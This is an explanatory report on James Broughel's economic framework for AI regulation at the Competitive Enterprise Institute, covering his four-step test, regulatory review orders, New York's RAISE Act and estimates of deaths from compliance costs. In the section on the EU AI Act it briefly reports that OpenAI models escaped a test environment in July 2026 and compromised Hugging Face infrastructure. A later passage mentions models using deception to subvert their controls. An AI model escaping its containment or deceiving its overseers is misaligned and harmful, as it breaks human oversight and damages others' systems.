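# James Broughel's analysis of AI regulation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute

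## Who James Broughel is and the regulatory economics he works from

James Broughel is an American economist who studies how governments make regulations and how those regulations affect economic growth. He did most of his writing on artificial intelligence (AI) while he was a senior fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a libertarian think tank in Washington, D.C. His main work on the subject is *Rules for Robots*, a CEI paper he published in October 2023.

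By then politicians, companies and researchers had called for a federal AI agency, for licences for advanced AI products, and for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Broughel complained that advocates of these proposals rarely demonstrated a problem or explained how the remedy would work. *Rules for Robots* still accepts regulation where current law is inadequate and markets fail substantially, and it lists twelve kinds of AI risk, from data security and biased software to autonomous weapons and existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of equally lasting harm to civilisation). Most of his analysis follows from his demand that anyone proposing AI regulation answer the same questions that a federal agency has to answer about its own draft rules.

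### Career

Broughel grew up in Newton, Massachusetts, and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in economics at Hunter College in New York. He received his doctorate from George Mason University in Virginia in 2017, according to his profile from the Foundation for Economic Education. He then worked as a senior research fellow at the university's Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours market solutions, and taught as an adjunct at George Mason's law school.

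At Mercatus he helped to develop State RegData, an index for comparing regulation across the American states. The index counts words such as "shall" and "must" in state codes, so it measures the amount of regulation, not the good or harm it does. He also wrote his book there, *Regulation and Economic Growth: Applying Economic Theory to Public Policy*, and the effect of rules on growth later became a large part of his case against hasty AI regulation. The Mercatus Center's *James Broughel* page lists among his last work there a standard exercise in his field, a revision of an agency's economic analysis, in this case for the federal emergency standard on COVID-19 vaccination and testing at work.

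The Competitive Enterprise Institute hired Broughel from Mercatus as a senior fellow "with a focus on innovation and dynamism". He held the post by 19 October 2023, when *Rules for Robots* appeared. In February 2024 he spoke at a private lunch in New York on what the institute called "resilient AI policy". That year he was also a visiting fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, where he studied state environmental permitting and its effect on small businesses. He writes a regular column for Forbes, mostly on energy and cryptocurrency and sometimes on AI.

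He has since left CEI. He was still publishing there in mid-2025, but CEI's *James Broughel* now describes him in the past tense. America First Policy Institute's *James Broughel* lists him as Senior Research Advisor in that organisation's Office for Fiscal and Regulatory Analysis. Former officials of the first Trump administration founded the America First Policy Institute in 2021.

Fred L. Smith Jr. founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in 1984. It is a non-profit that raises money from private donors and calls itself America's leading advocate of regulatory reform. It favours fewer and lighter rules in fields including energy, banking, labour and telecommunications. Smith wrote the concluding essay of a 1997 CEI book on the costs of the Kyoto climate treaty, and Broughel draws on that essay in his analysis of AI. Others now speak for CEI on AI. When President Trump signed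 an executive order on advanced AI in 2026, Wayne Crews and Jessica Melugin gave CEI's response in *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*. They welcomed the absence of mandatory licensing, and Crews warned against the government picking "trusted partners" among AI firms.

Broughel wrote about AI at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, and his choice of examples tends to favour that position. But over four decades, Republican and Democratic administrations both helped build the method he recommends.

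### The economic vocabulary

That method relies on a few concepts, including market failure. Broughel uses the term for cases where markets leave unmet a need that could be met at an acceptable price, for example because people lack information or cannot coordinate. An employer might be willing to pay more for hiring software that treats applicants fairly, but buy a worse product because only the vendors know how their systems perform.

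This definition of market failure is a little unusual, because textbooks tend to begin with harm to third parties, such as from a factory's smoke, while Broughel begins with the unserved customer. The two can be reconciled. For example, a woman whose face appears in a fabricated video is a harmed third party, but she is also an unserved customer, because she would pay the maker to stop but cannot find him or bargain with him. Still, starting with the customer makes some AI harms harder to see as market failures, because the people harmed never took part in the market. Broughel adds that regulations, such as occupational licensing, are themselves often the root cause of an apparent market failure, because they keep out the entrepreneurs who would have met the need.

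Opportunity cost is what people give up when they put money, time or a technology to one use instead of another. If an engineer spends a month on compliance reports, the opportunity cost is whatever she would have built or repaired instead. Opportunity costs don't appear in budgets, and economists of Broughel's school think politicians neglect them for that reason.

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money and compares the totals. A rule that costs firms $50 million a year and prevents $80 million of fraud has a net benefit of $30 million. Nearly all the disagreement is about how to price a life or a loss of privacy, and how to treat effects that nobody can yet measure.

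Risk-risk analysis compares the risks a rule reduces with the risks it creates, leaving money aside. A long testing period for driverless cars would prevent some crashes from faulty software, but in the meantime human drivers would keep causing crashes that the cars might have avoided.

The precautionary principle is the view that an activity that may cause serious harm should be restricted before the harm is proved. A regulator who follows it would keep a new diagnostic system out of hospitals until the maker had shown it to be safe, even if nobody had evidence of an injury. Much of Broughel's disagreement with advocates of AI regulation is about this burden of proof, which he places on the regulator rather than the innovator.

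### What agencies have to show before they regulate

A series of presidential orders puts the burden of justifying a rule on the regulator, at least on paper. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 directed agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which requires only that benefits "justify" costs, leaving room for benefits that are hard to price. Barack Obama reaffirmed that order's principles in 2011 through Executive Order 13563, which directs agencies to count both quantitative and qualitative effects and to use the "least burdensome tools" that achieve their goals (Federal Register, 2011).

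Executive Order 12866 requires an agency to first identify the problem a rule is meant to address, including any failure of private markets or public institutions, and assess how serious it is. The agency must then consider alternatives and weigh their costs and benefits. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office within the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews significant draft rules before they are published. Rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more require the most demanding analysis.

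Circular A-4 is OMB's manual for that analysis. Under the 2003 version, which Broughel uses, an analysis should state why the rule is needed, set out alternatives, and estimate the costs and benefits of each. The circular also sets technical details such as the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses are marked down to compare them with present ones. Broughel distils four steps from the order and the circular, starting with demonstrating a problem and ending with ranking the possible solutions.

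Executive Order 12866 governs agencies, not Congress or international bodies. Broughel says the same principles should apply to legislative proposals and to proposals from international organisations. This is a reasonable recommendation, since a statute can commit agencies for decades, but it is not existing practice. Many of the AI proposals he criticised in 2023 were ideas for legislation, so their sponsors broke no rule by omitting a cost-benefit analysis.

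### The order and the circular since 2023

*Rules for Robots* describes its principles as "well agreed-upon". On 9 November 2023, three weeks after the paper came out, OMB replaced its 2003 manual, Circular A-4, following an order by President Biden on modernising regulatory review. The new version departed from the old one on several points that had long divided economists. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the final version set the default discount rate at 2 percent, recommended that agencies take a global view of a rule's effects, and kept the draft's advice on distributional weighting, which counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poor person than to a rich one.

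The discount rate alone can decide whether a regulation's estimated benefits exceed its costs. The 2003 circular set rates of 3 and 7 percent for agencies to use. At 7 percent, preventing $1 million of damage fifty years from now is worth about $34,000 today. At 3 percent it is worth about $228,000, and at 2 percent about $372,000. For AI harms that might occur decades from now, the choice of manual can therefore change the present value of prevention by a factor of ten, even if the evidence is the same.

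The 2023 circular lasted less than fifteen months. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the circular and reinstate the version of 17 September 2003 (Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2025). Trump also revoked the Biden order behind the 2023 circular. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement, regretted this, and its note *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* counts the Biden changes as improvements. Broughel's manual is therefore in force again. However, the episode suggests that the agreement he had in mind covers the outline of the method but not the numbers.

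Executive Order 12866 also remains in force, and it now covers more agencies. In February 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14215 amended the order's definition of "agency" to include the independent regulatory commissions, which had previously published their rules without OIRA's review. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy remains exempt. The extension matters for AI because these commissions include the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which both have an interest in how companies use the technology. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list dated 19 July 2026, shows that reviews under the order continue.

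The analysis inside the review has weakened. Executive Order 14192 requires an agency to eliminate ten existing rules for each new one and to cover the new rule's costs with the savings. A rule that costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm would easily pass a cost-benefit test, but the ten-for-one requirement counts neither that $100 million nor the benefits of the ten eliminated rules. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, conclude that the requirement effectively replaces the cost-benefit test with a comparison of costs and cost savings. Their criticism carries some weight here because W. Kip Viscusi, a leading economist of risk, works in the same tradition as Broughel and has written with him on the deaths that costly regulation can cause.

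Repeals now face even less scrutiny. In October 2025 Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, cut the maximum review time for deregulatory actions from 120 days to 28, and to 14 for repeals of rules an agency considers "facially unlawful". Fraas and colleagues report that his memorandum also dropped requirements for regulatory analysis. They also point to a January 2026 rule on gas turbine emissions, for which the Environmental Protection Agency declined to put a money value on the health benefits, citing uncertainty. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) is less critical, concluding that the administration has kept core tenets of the system, although impact analysis "appears to be taking a back seat to legal analysis".

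Broughel conceded in 2023 that regulators follow these principles inconsistently, so lapses alone do not refute him. The newer difficulty concerns repeals. If an agency must prove a problem before it adds a rule, by the same logic it must show that a repeal does more good than harm. The government that restored his preferred manual has largely exempted itself from this requirement.

### His writings on AI

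CEI used his framework in its lobbying. In January 2025 it published *Free to Prosper*, an agenda for the 119th Congress, whose AI chapter, *Artificial intelligence*, lists Broughel and Melugin as its experts. The chapter repeats the four steps and asks Congress to resist licensing and other compulsory pre-approval of AI models, to create no federal AI agency, and to consider overriding sweeping state laws. It is more skeptical about existential risks than Broughel was in 2023, when he wrote that they deserve careful evaluation, and priority once someone shows the danger to be large enough. The chapter calls them "highly speculative" and, while it allows for monitoring, encourages Congress to focus on data security and election interference.

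Broughel's other work for CEI in 2025 dealt with environmental permits, deregulation and the Environmental Protection Agency's programme for assessing chemical risks. His main publications on AI, with the chapter, are these:

- 19 October 2023: *Rules for Robots* (CEI), which sets out the four-step test and applies it to the AI proposals of the day.
- 5 June 2024: "California's SB 1047 Won't Address Existential Risks From AI" (Forbes), which criticises a California bill on the safety of advanced models.
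- January 2025: the AI chapter of *Free to Prosper* (CEI), which names him as an expert and turns the framework into requests to Congress.

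## The four-step test for proposed AI rules

Broughel's test requires anyone who proposes an AI rule to demonstrate a problem, define the desired outcome, list alternative solutions and rank them. His Competitive Enterprise Institute paper gives a checklist for each step. In the institute's short companion piece, *It's time to bring reason to emotional AI debates*, he wrote that most discussions of AI regulation did not even pass the first step.

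### Demonstrating a problem

The first step requires the most evidence. A proponent must identify a market failure or a "government failure", Broughel's term for an inefficiency that government itself causes. The proponent must show that the failure is real and either severe or systemic, then explain its cause and support the explanation with verifiable evidence. Broughel imagines a regulator who claims that AI misinformation affected an election. The claim may be plausible, but a few well-chosen examples would not be enough to support it, especially as grounds for a federal rule.

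Broughel uses a leaky roof to explain the search for causes. Mopping the floor does not repair the hole above it. He applies this to a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than people of other races. A regulator could order auditors to review the system's output by hand and correct the mistakes, but the system would keep making them. If the developer trained it on too few images of some groups, better training data would be the lasting fix.

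This is sensible engineering, but the economic analysis is incomplete. Unrepresentative data may explain why the software makes mistakes, but not why a vendor sold it in that state or why a police department bought it. A likely reason is that the person the police wrongly stop is not the customer, so neither the vendor nor the department bears the full harm of the error. A rule about training data would not change that incentive. It would also tell developers how to build their products, which Broughel discourages at the third step. Making vendors liable for wrongful matches, or requiring similar error rates across groups, would come closer to fixing the underlying problem.

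### Defining the outcome

Broughel wants regulators to set a measurable goal. It should describe a result in a particular setting, such as a specific reduction in AI-generated misinformation, rather than the use of a favoured technology. He says regulators should state in advance which data will track progress, how and how often they will collect them, and which interim results would lead them to change course. He suggests using counts of misinformation reports or privacy violations, and surveys of perceived fairness. He is not very concerned about early failures as long as the data reveal them.

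A list of values fails this step. Microsoft's principles for responsible AI included "fairness" and "transparency", and the framework of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, included "accountability" and "innovation". Broughel rated the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights as only slightly more specific. His judgment is a little harsh, since the sponsors wrote these documents before drafting any rules. Still, nobody could tell five years later whether a law had achieved "accountability". His own indicators also need careful interpretation, since reports of misinformation can rise simply because reporting has become easier.

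### Listing the alternatives

Regulators often analyse only the policy they have already chosen. To show how much wider the choice usually is, Broughel lists nine ways to make self-driving cars safer:

1. take no action
2. encourage a self-regulatory organisation that sets and enforces standards for its members
3. require safety tests before deployment
4. encourage voluntary guidelines for testing
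5. enforce strict maintenance and upgrade schedules
6. set minimum performance standards for various conditions
7. write liability laws for accidents
8. establish a federal database of incidents
9. encourage the industry to develop its own database

In Broughel's view, a regulator who compares several versions of mandatory testing has still considered only one option. Each option also needs a theory of how it would work and evidence for that theory. The baseline is taking no action, which requires a forecast of whether the problem will grow or resolve itself.

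Broughel presents the instruments in a fairly clear order, starting with those that leave firms the most freedom, though he never explicitly ranks them. Licensing comes last because of what he writes about it elsewhere in the paper.

| Instrument | Broughel's AI example | His reservation |
|---|---|---|
| No action | Wait and see whether the problem resolves itself | May not work for existential risks |
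| Streamlining | Fewer rules on AI development, to help small firms and open-source projects | None stated |
| Private governance and voluntary standards | An industry ethics code; guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology | Often too vague |
| Existing law | Privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and car safety rules | May leave gaps |
| Disclosure | Publishing certain aspects of an algorithm's code | Intrusive audits; loss of trade secrets |
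| Economic incentives | Tradable permits for data or computing power; tax breaks; penalties | Inefficient if badly designed |
| Performance standards | A required accuracy for object recognition in cars | Better than mandating a technology such as lidar |
| Licensing | Government permission before a firm can enter the market | Barriers to entry; regulatory capture |

Broughel would also adjust any of these by firm size, because compliance can burden small firms more. He considers registration less burdensome than licensing.

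The order ranks instruments by flexibility, not effectiveness. A light instrument lets firms find the cheapest solution, but this helps only if they have a reason to look for one. If the facial recognition vendor loses no sales when its system makes errors, a voluntary code will probably change little. The order is therefore best treated as a starting presumption, which the fourth step can overturn.

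### Ranking them

Broughel recommends three methods for the ranking: cost-benefit analysis, risk-risk analysis and cost-effectiveness analysis. The last takes a goal as given and compares each option's cost per unit of success, such as each fraud prevented. He also wants regulators to consider who bears the costs, and to invite public comment in case they have missed something.

The methods can favour different rules. Suppose one anti-fraud rule costs $1 million and prevents 1,000 frauds, while a stricter rule costs $10 million and prevents 5,000. The milder rule is more cost-effective, at $1,000 per fraud prevented against $2,000. But if each fraud costs its victim $5,000, the stricter rule has a net benefit of $15 million and the milder one only $4 million. Broughel advises using a combination of methods but doesn't say which to follow when they conflict. An analyst who already favours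 lighter or heavier regulation can therefore pick the method that supports that preference.

### Verdicts on the proposals of 2023

Broughel approved of the companies' efforts to regulate themselves and of the voluntary agreement the Biden administration announced with leading AI firms in July 2023, although he asked what the promised testing would involve. He also thought discussions of regulation should perhaps start with government abuse of AI. He was much less impressed by the more ambitious proposals.

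Broughel thought the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's open letter failed the first step, because he saw little evidence for its premise that more computing power meant more risk. He added that Elon Musk had signed the letter and then launched an AI company, but this is irrelevant to the letter's argument, and the objection about computing power is more serious. Legislators have since used computing power as a rough marker of which models to watch, but requiring disclosure for a model takes much weaker evidence than stopping work on it.

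Broughel argued against an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency by citing that agency's mixed record, with Iran and North Korea as continuing challenges. The third step of his own test requires comparing that record with a world that had no such agency, which he did not do.

Broughel accused the sponsors of a national AI commission of avoiding difficult questions. He argued that agencies already had authority over many uses of AI and that a commission would look for ways to justify its existence, so it might be better to wait for risks to emerge. This argument is in tension with his complaint that policymakers had very little information and that research needed urgent attention. A commission that studied AI risks could have supplied some of the evidence his first step requires.

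New York City's hiring law requires companies that use automated hiring software to notify applicants and have independent auditors test it for bias every year. The draft EU AI Act could have required licences for open-source models, and summaries of the copyrighted material in training data. Broughel said the costs of both could be substantial but did not estimate them. He also warned that the copyright provisions might drive leading companies out of the EU. At least one, OpenAI, has remained subject to EU oversight. In July 2026 its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

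### Licensing, incumbents and open source

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, echoed him within days, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. The libertarian magazine Reason reported that Altman called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy". That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included an agency and licensing in their framework for a federal law.

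Broughel is suspicious when dominant firms call for licensing. A large company can easily absorb the cost of a licence, but a start-up may not survive it. Large companies also have better access to the regulator, and their advantage grows as rules accumulate. Over time they can shape the rules to their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Broughel cites the Federal Communications Commission as an agency with a long history of it.

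Licensing would be especially hard on open-source developers. They publish models for others to copy and modify, often lack the revenue to pay for an approval process, and can't promise a regulator what strangers will do with the copies. Broughel believed licensing would badly hinder open-source development just as it was beginning to challenge the large companies. He suggested that this may be the main aim of some proposals, though he offered little evidence of this.

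People who want more regulation than he does share part of this view. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but concludes that AI needs enforceable standards and a dedicated regulator. Noah (2026), writing from the left, warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*.

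Broughel's evidence comes mostly from occupational licensing, which he says often brings little or no gain in quality or safety. The comparison with AI is loose because an occupational licence covers a person, whose mistakes usually harm one client at a time, whereas an AI licence would cover a product that millions of people might use. Drug approval is a closer parallel, but he dismisses it in a few lines. His case against AI licences was therefore a theory supported by evidence from a related field, and the advocates of licensing had roughly the same kind of support.

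The case for approval before release has become stronger since Broughel wrote. Posner, in *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, points to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit hidden flaws in the software that runs banks and power grids. Anthropic delayed the public release and gave more than 40 organisations access so they could fix the flaws. Broughel could reply that Anthropic did this without a licensing regime, but without one the public has to rely on the next developer being as careful.

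Broughel would consider licensing only if its advocates presented a clear path to success, gave small businesses and open-source projects flexibility, and made repeal easy. He suggests a sunset clause, under which a licensing regime would expire unless there was strong evidence that it worked.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Broughel does not appear to have written about it. This report applies his test to the law, but he might reach a different conclusion.

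The law covers "frontier developers", who train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

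The law meets about half of Broughel's first step. The legislature found "concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, which he would call speculation. It also found that some developers were not providing consistent and sufficient information about safety. That is an information gap, one of the market failures he recognises, although the findings contain no data on its size. One possible cause is that AI companies have no clear business interest in disclosing certain facts about training that policymakers probably need, as Frazier (2026) notes in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*.

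The legislature precisely defined a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. But it didn't specify what would count as success, such as how much lower the risk should be in five years. From 2028 a new state office will publish annual summaries of reported incidents, which would give Broughel some of the tracking data he wants. But a year with few reports could mean either that the models were safe or that companies didn't report incidents.

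The RAISE Act does best on the choice of instrument. Broughel puts disclosure first among new regulations, and companies write their own safety frameworks, so the state does not dictate a design. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor, said "all the RAISE Act does" is turn voluntary commitments into law. The weakness is that a company can write itself an undemanding framework.

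The revenue threshold also addresses much of Broughel's concern about small firms. The legislature added it in the 2026 amendment, which cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act exempts companies that only build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. But Frazier reports that start-ups dispute that such thresholds spare them the burden. Large developers must also register and help pay for the new office. This resembles a licence, because they may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current filing, but the act contains no procedure for refusing a filing.

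The legislature's findings omit the fourth step, since they neither compare alternatives nor estimate costs. Whether the law's benefits would exceed its costs depends on the size and likelihood of disasters that have not happened, for which the evidence is weakest. For example, if ten companies each spent $2 million a year on compliance, the total would be $20 million a year. The law would break even if it cut the yearly probability of a single $1 billion disaster by two percentage points, or that of a $100 billion disaster by 0.02 points.

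Broughel warns that rules accumulate, so he would probably object most to what may be added later. The act has no sunset clause, and the office can add reporting requirements by regulation. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul has said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch".

His warning about a patchwork of state laws has held up less well in this area. California allows 15 days for incident reports and New York allows 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share definitions and core obligations, and together form a coherent regime.

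### Fast harms and private evidence

The main objection to Broughel's test is that proof of systemic harm may come too late. Waiting is tolerable for biased hiring software, where the harm builds up over many cases and a legislature can still correct it. With a catastrophic cyberattack or an engineered pathogen, the first clear proof may be the disaster itself. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024) calls for strong oversight and transparent reporting for the most advanced systems, so that governments can act earlier.

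Broughel does accept strict precautions where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as legal limits on software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. He also presumes that early signs would precede an AI catastrophe. This does not settle cases where the harm would be irreversible but nobody outside the AI companies can tell how likely it is. His separate procedure for existential risk would not cover the many serious harms that fall well short of extinction.

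Early signs are useful only if someone reports them. The public learned of OpenAI's July incident because the company disclosed it. Broughel could cite this as evidence that firms have reasons to be open, but such evidence leaves out the incidents that companies conceal. Even the RAISE Act might not require a developer to report a similar event. If the escape caused no deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer would have to report it only if the model had used deception to subvert its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

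Broughel tolerates disclosure rules, which are the natural way to obtain evidence of a problem. But he lists disclosure at the third step, after the proponent has already proved that the problem exists. Read strictly, the test requires regulators to have the evidence before they may ask for it. The simplest fix is to require less proof for rules meant mainly to gather information, and to keep the full burden of proof for bans and licences.

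His best argument against such leniency is that rules tend to stay and accumulate, so a mistake can constrain policy for years. Recent changes to state laws are only weak evidence against this. New York reduced the penalties in its RAISE Act, and in September 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed their law on algorithmic discrimination by almost five months, according to Built In. But both changes came before the laws took effect, when no office yet depended on them and no company had spent years complying. A sunset clause would address much of his concern with little downside, because a reporting rule that produced nothing useful would lapse unless legislators voted to keep it.

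## What regulation costs in growth and in lives

Broughel's reluctance to regulate early depends on his claim that regulations themselves cause harm, including deaths. He makes the general argument in his criticism of the precautionary principle, and he has tried to estimate the number of deaths in work with W. Kip Viscusi.

### The case against precaution

Broughel objects to the precautionary principle on the grounds that no option is truly safe. A regulator who holds back a technology because it might injure people also holds back whatever good it would have done. He follows the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that the principle gives no guidance because it ignores the risks of precautions. Applied consistently, the principle would forbid a regulator from approving an unproven diagnostic system and also from withholding it, since the system might save patients.

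Broughel's example is golden rice, which scientists engineered to produce beta-carotene as a remedy for vitamin A deficiency. In his Competitive Enterprise Institute paper, he blames European rules on genetically modified organisms for delaying the rice by "as much as ten years" and for the loss of countless lives in poor countries. He attributes the figure to "some estimates" and cites Ed Regis's 2019 book on the rice.

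Ten years is therefore the top of a range, and the true delay could be much shorter. To blame regulation for all of it, Broughel would have to show that the rice was otherwise ready for farmers, because breeding a new trait into local varieties takes years under any rules. He would also have to explain how European rules delayed a crop meant for the developing world. He does neither, and he doesn't estimate the number of deaths. The example illustrates how precaution can cause deaths, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

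There is a firmer number for medical implants. Gans (2024), an economist who studies AI adoption, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on implants fell by 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability law. Patents are only a rough measure of useful innovation, but the finding supports Broughel's worry about stifled innovation. It also slightly complicates his own recommendations, since liability law is one of the alternatives he recommends considering for self-driving cars.

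Sunstein's objection is strongest against a principle that would forbid every unproven risk. It is weaker against a narrower principle that lets a regulator delay a technology only when the delay is reversible and the harm is not. Broughel himself accepts precaution in some cases of likely and irreversible disaster. Much then depends on what would be lost through the delay.

### Deaths from compliance costs

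Broughel claims that expensive rules cause deaths by making people poorer. Households pay for regulation through higher prices and lower wages, which leaves them less to spend on doctors, safer cars and better food. The loss may be tiny for each household, but across a country it should cause some additional deaths. Economists call this the "richer is safer" hypothesis and associate it with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

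Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimate how much regulatory cost leads to one death. They begin with the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people demand for taking small risks of death. They use $9.4 million, the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2015. For example, if workers want an extra $940 a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 chance of dying, 10,000 of them together receive $9.4 million for one expected death.

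They also need to know how much of each extra dollar people spend on health. Health care takes between 10.9 and 17.8 percent of income, depending on how one counts insurance and public spending. Broughel and Viscusi assume that health spending rises by 0.7 percent when income rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the two gives between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of each extra dollar. The cost per death follows by division:

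cost per death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar spent on health

Suppose people cut their health spending by ten cents for every dollar of income they lose. A $94 million loss of income then reduces health spending by $9.4 million, which counts as one death in the model. The full calculation gives an income loss of $75.4 million to $123.2 million per death, in 2015 dollars. *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2021) raised the range to $83.1 million to $133.8 million for 2019, with a midpoint of $108.5 million.

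A hypothetical federal rule that required audits of AI systems used in medicine and cost $1 billion a year would cause about nine deaths a year at the midpoint, and between 7.5 and 12 across the range. If the audits prevented 40 fatal errors a year, the rule would save about 31 lives a year on balance.

The same rule would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. At $9.4 million each, the 40 lives are worth $376 million, far less than the $1 billion cost. The mortality test is therefore much easier to pass, and mainly very wasteful rules fail it. Broughel and Viscusi compared their threshold with nine air pollution rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, whose average costs ranged from $200,000 to $24 million per life saved. All nine passed on those averages, but the two economists stressed that the estimates were so uncertain that the rules might save nobody. An early version of President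 Trump's travel ban failed, based on a Cato Institute analyst's estimate that it cost $525.5 million per life saved.

The test matters even less for cheap rules. If New York's RAISE Act cost companies $20 million a year, as in the previous section's example, it would cause about one death every five years.

Analysts should also be careful about adding these nine deaths to a cost-benefit analysis, as Broughel and Viscusi suggest they could. The billion dollars already includes the money people would have spent on their health, so adding the deaths to the full cost would count part of the harm twice.

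### How contested the estimate is

The idea that regulation can increase deaths by lowering incomes has been challenged before. In 1992 the Office of Management and Budget suspended its review of a workplace air-quality rule, arguing that the rule might increase deaths. Congress's auditors objected that the link between income and mortality was only a correlation. Poor health can reduce income, and education may improve both health and income.

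Broughel and Viscusi avoid that problem by deriving their figure from theory, but they rely on the strong assumption that the last dollar people spend on health buys as much survival as the value of a statistical life implies. If much of that spending does little to keep people alive, losing it would cause fewer deaths than they estimate.

The direct evidence Broughel and Viscusi review is mixed. One study found that mortality fell by 2 percent in American counties four or more years after a casino opened on Native American land and brought in new income. A study of Swedish lottery winners found no evidence that wealth affected adult mortality. They reply that most studies finding no effect cover only a few years or only adults, while poverty probably does the most harm in childhood. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim harder to test.

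Earlier American studies, which relied on observed incomes and deaths, put the cost per death at $8 million to $26 million, so the $1 billion rule would cause between 38 and 125 deaths a year. Broughel and Viscusi consider these cost figures too low, for the reasons the auditors gave, which makes their own estimate the cautious one among economists who accept the effect. Across all the studies, estimates for the same rule range from roughly zero to more than a hundred deaths a year.

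Broughel and Viscusi also disagree about the value of a statistical life, the main input to their joint estimate. Broughel, in *Rethinking the Value of Life*, finds conceptual problems with it, including the practice of basing it on what current citizens are willing to pay. Viscusi defended it in The Regulatory Review's *Failing to Think Properly About the Value of a Statistical Life* (2020), and complained that it was unclear how Broughel wanted to value reductions in mortality at all. If the true value were half as large, the cost per death would also halve, and the billion-dollar rule would cause about 18 deaths.

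### How lost growth compounds

Compliance costs are only part of what Broughel fears. If regulation also reduces investment and invention, the economy grows more slowly, and the loss builds up. Take a household with an income of $100,000, and suppose regulation lowers annual growth from 2 percent to 1.8 percent:

| After | Income at 2% growth | Income at 1.8% growth | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
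| 10 years | $121,900 | $119,500 | 1.9% |
| 30 years | $181,100 | $170,800 | 5.7% |
| 50 years | $269,200 | $244,000 | 9.3% |

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to rules that lower the growth rate. A fixed cost of $1 billion a year does not compound in this way. It is about 0.003 percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and its share shrinks as the economy grows. Broughel would reply that some of the billion comes out of investment. Mercatus Center's *The Social Discount Rate*, a summary of his 2017 paper, emphasises that lost profits compound. At a 4 percent return, $1 billion that a company would have invested and kept reinvesting becomes $3.2 billion after thirty years and $7.1 billion after fifty.

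Broughel offers little evidence on whether particular AI rules would slow growth. In his 2023 paper he calls the benefits of AI "immense" and expects it to reshape health care, education and finance. He warns that hasty regulation would probably let China overtake the United States, but he quantifies none of these effects.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's case for going slowly

In July 2023, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) asked in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* whether it could ever make sense to slow the adoption of a promising technology. Broughel disliked the conclusion they reached.

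In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is larger the more capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, so society should begin with the least dangerous sectors and expand as its confidence grows.

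In a numerical example in the published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of twenty years before the disaster appears, and a 50 percent chance that a sector cannot switch back. Under their formula for updating beliefs, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after twenty years without a disaster and 3 percent after forty. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 percent.

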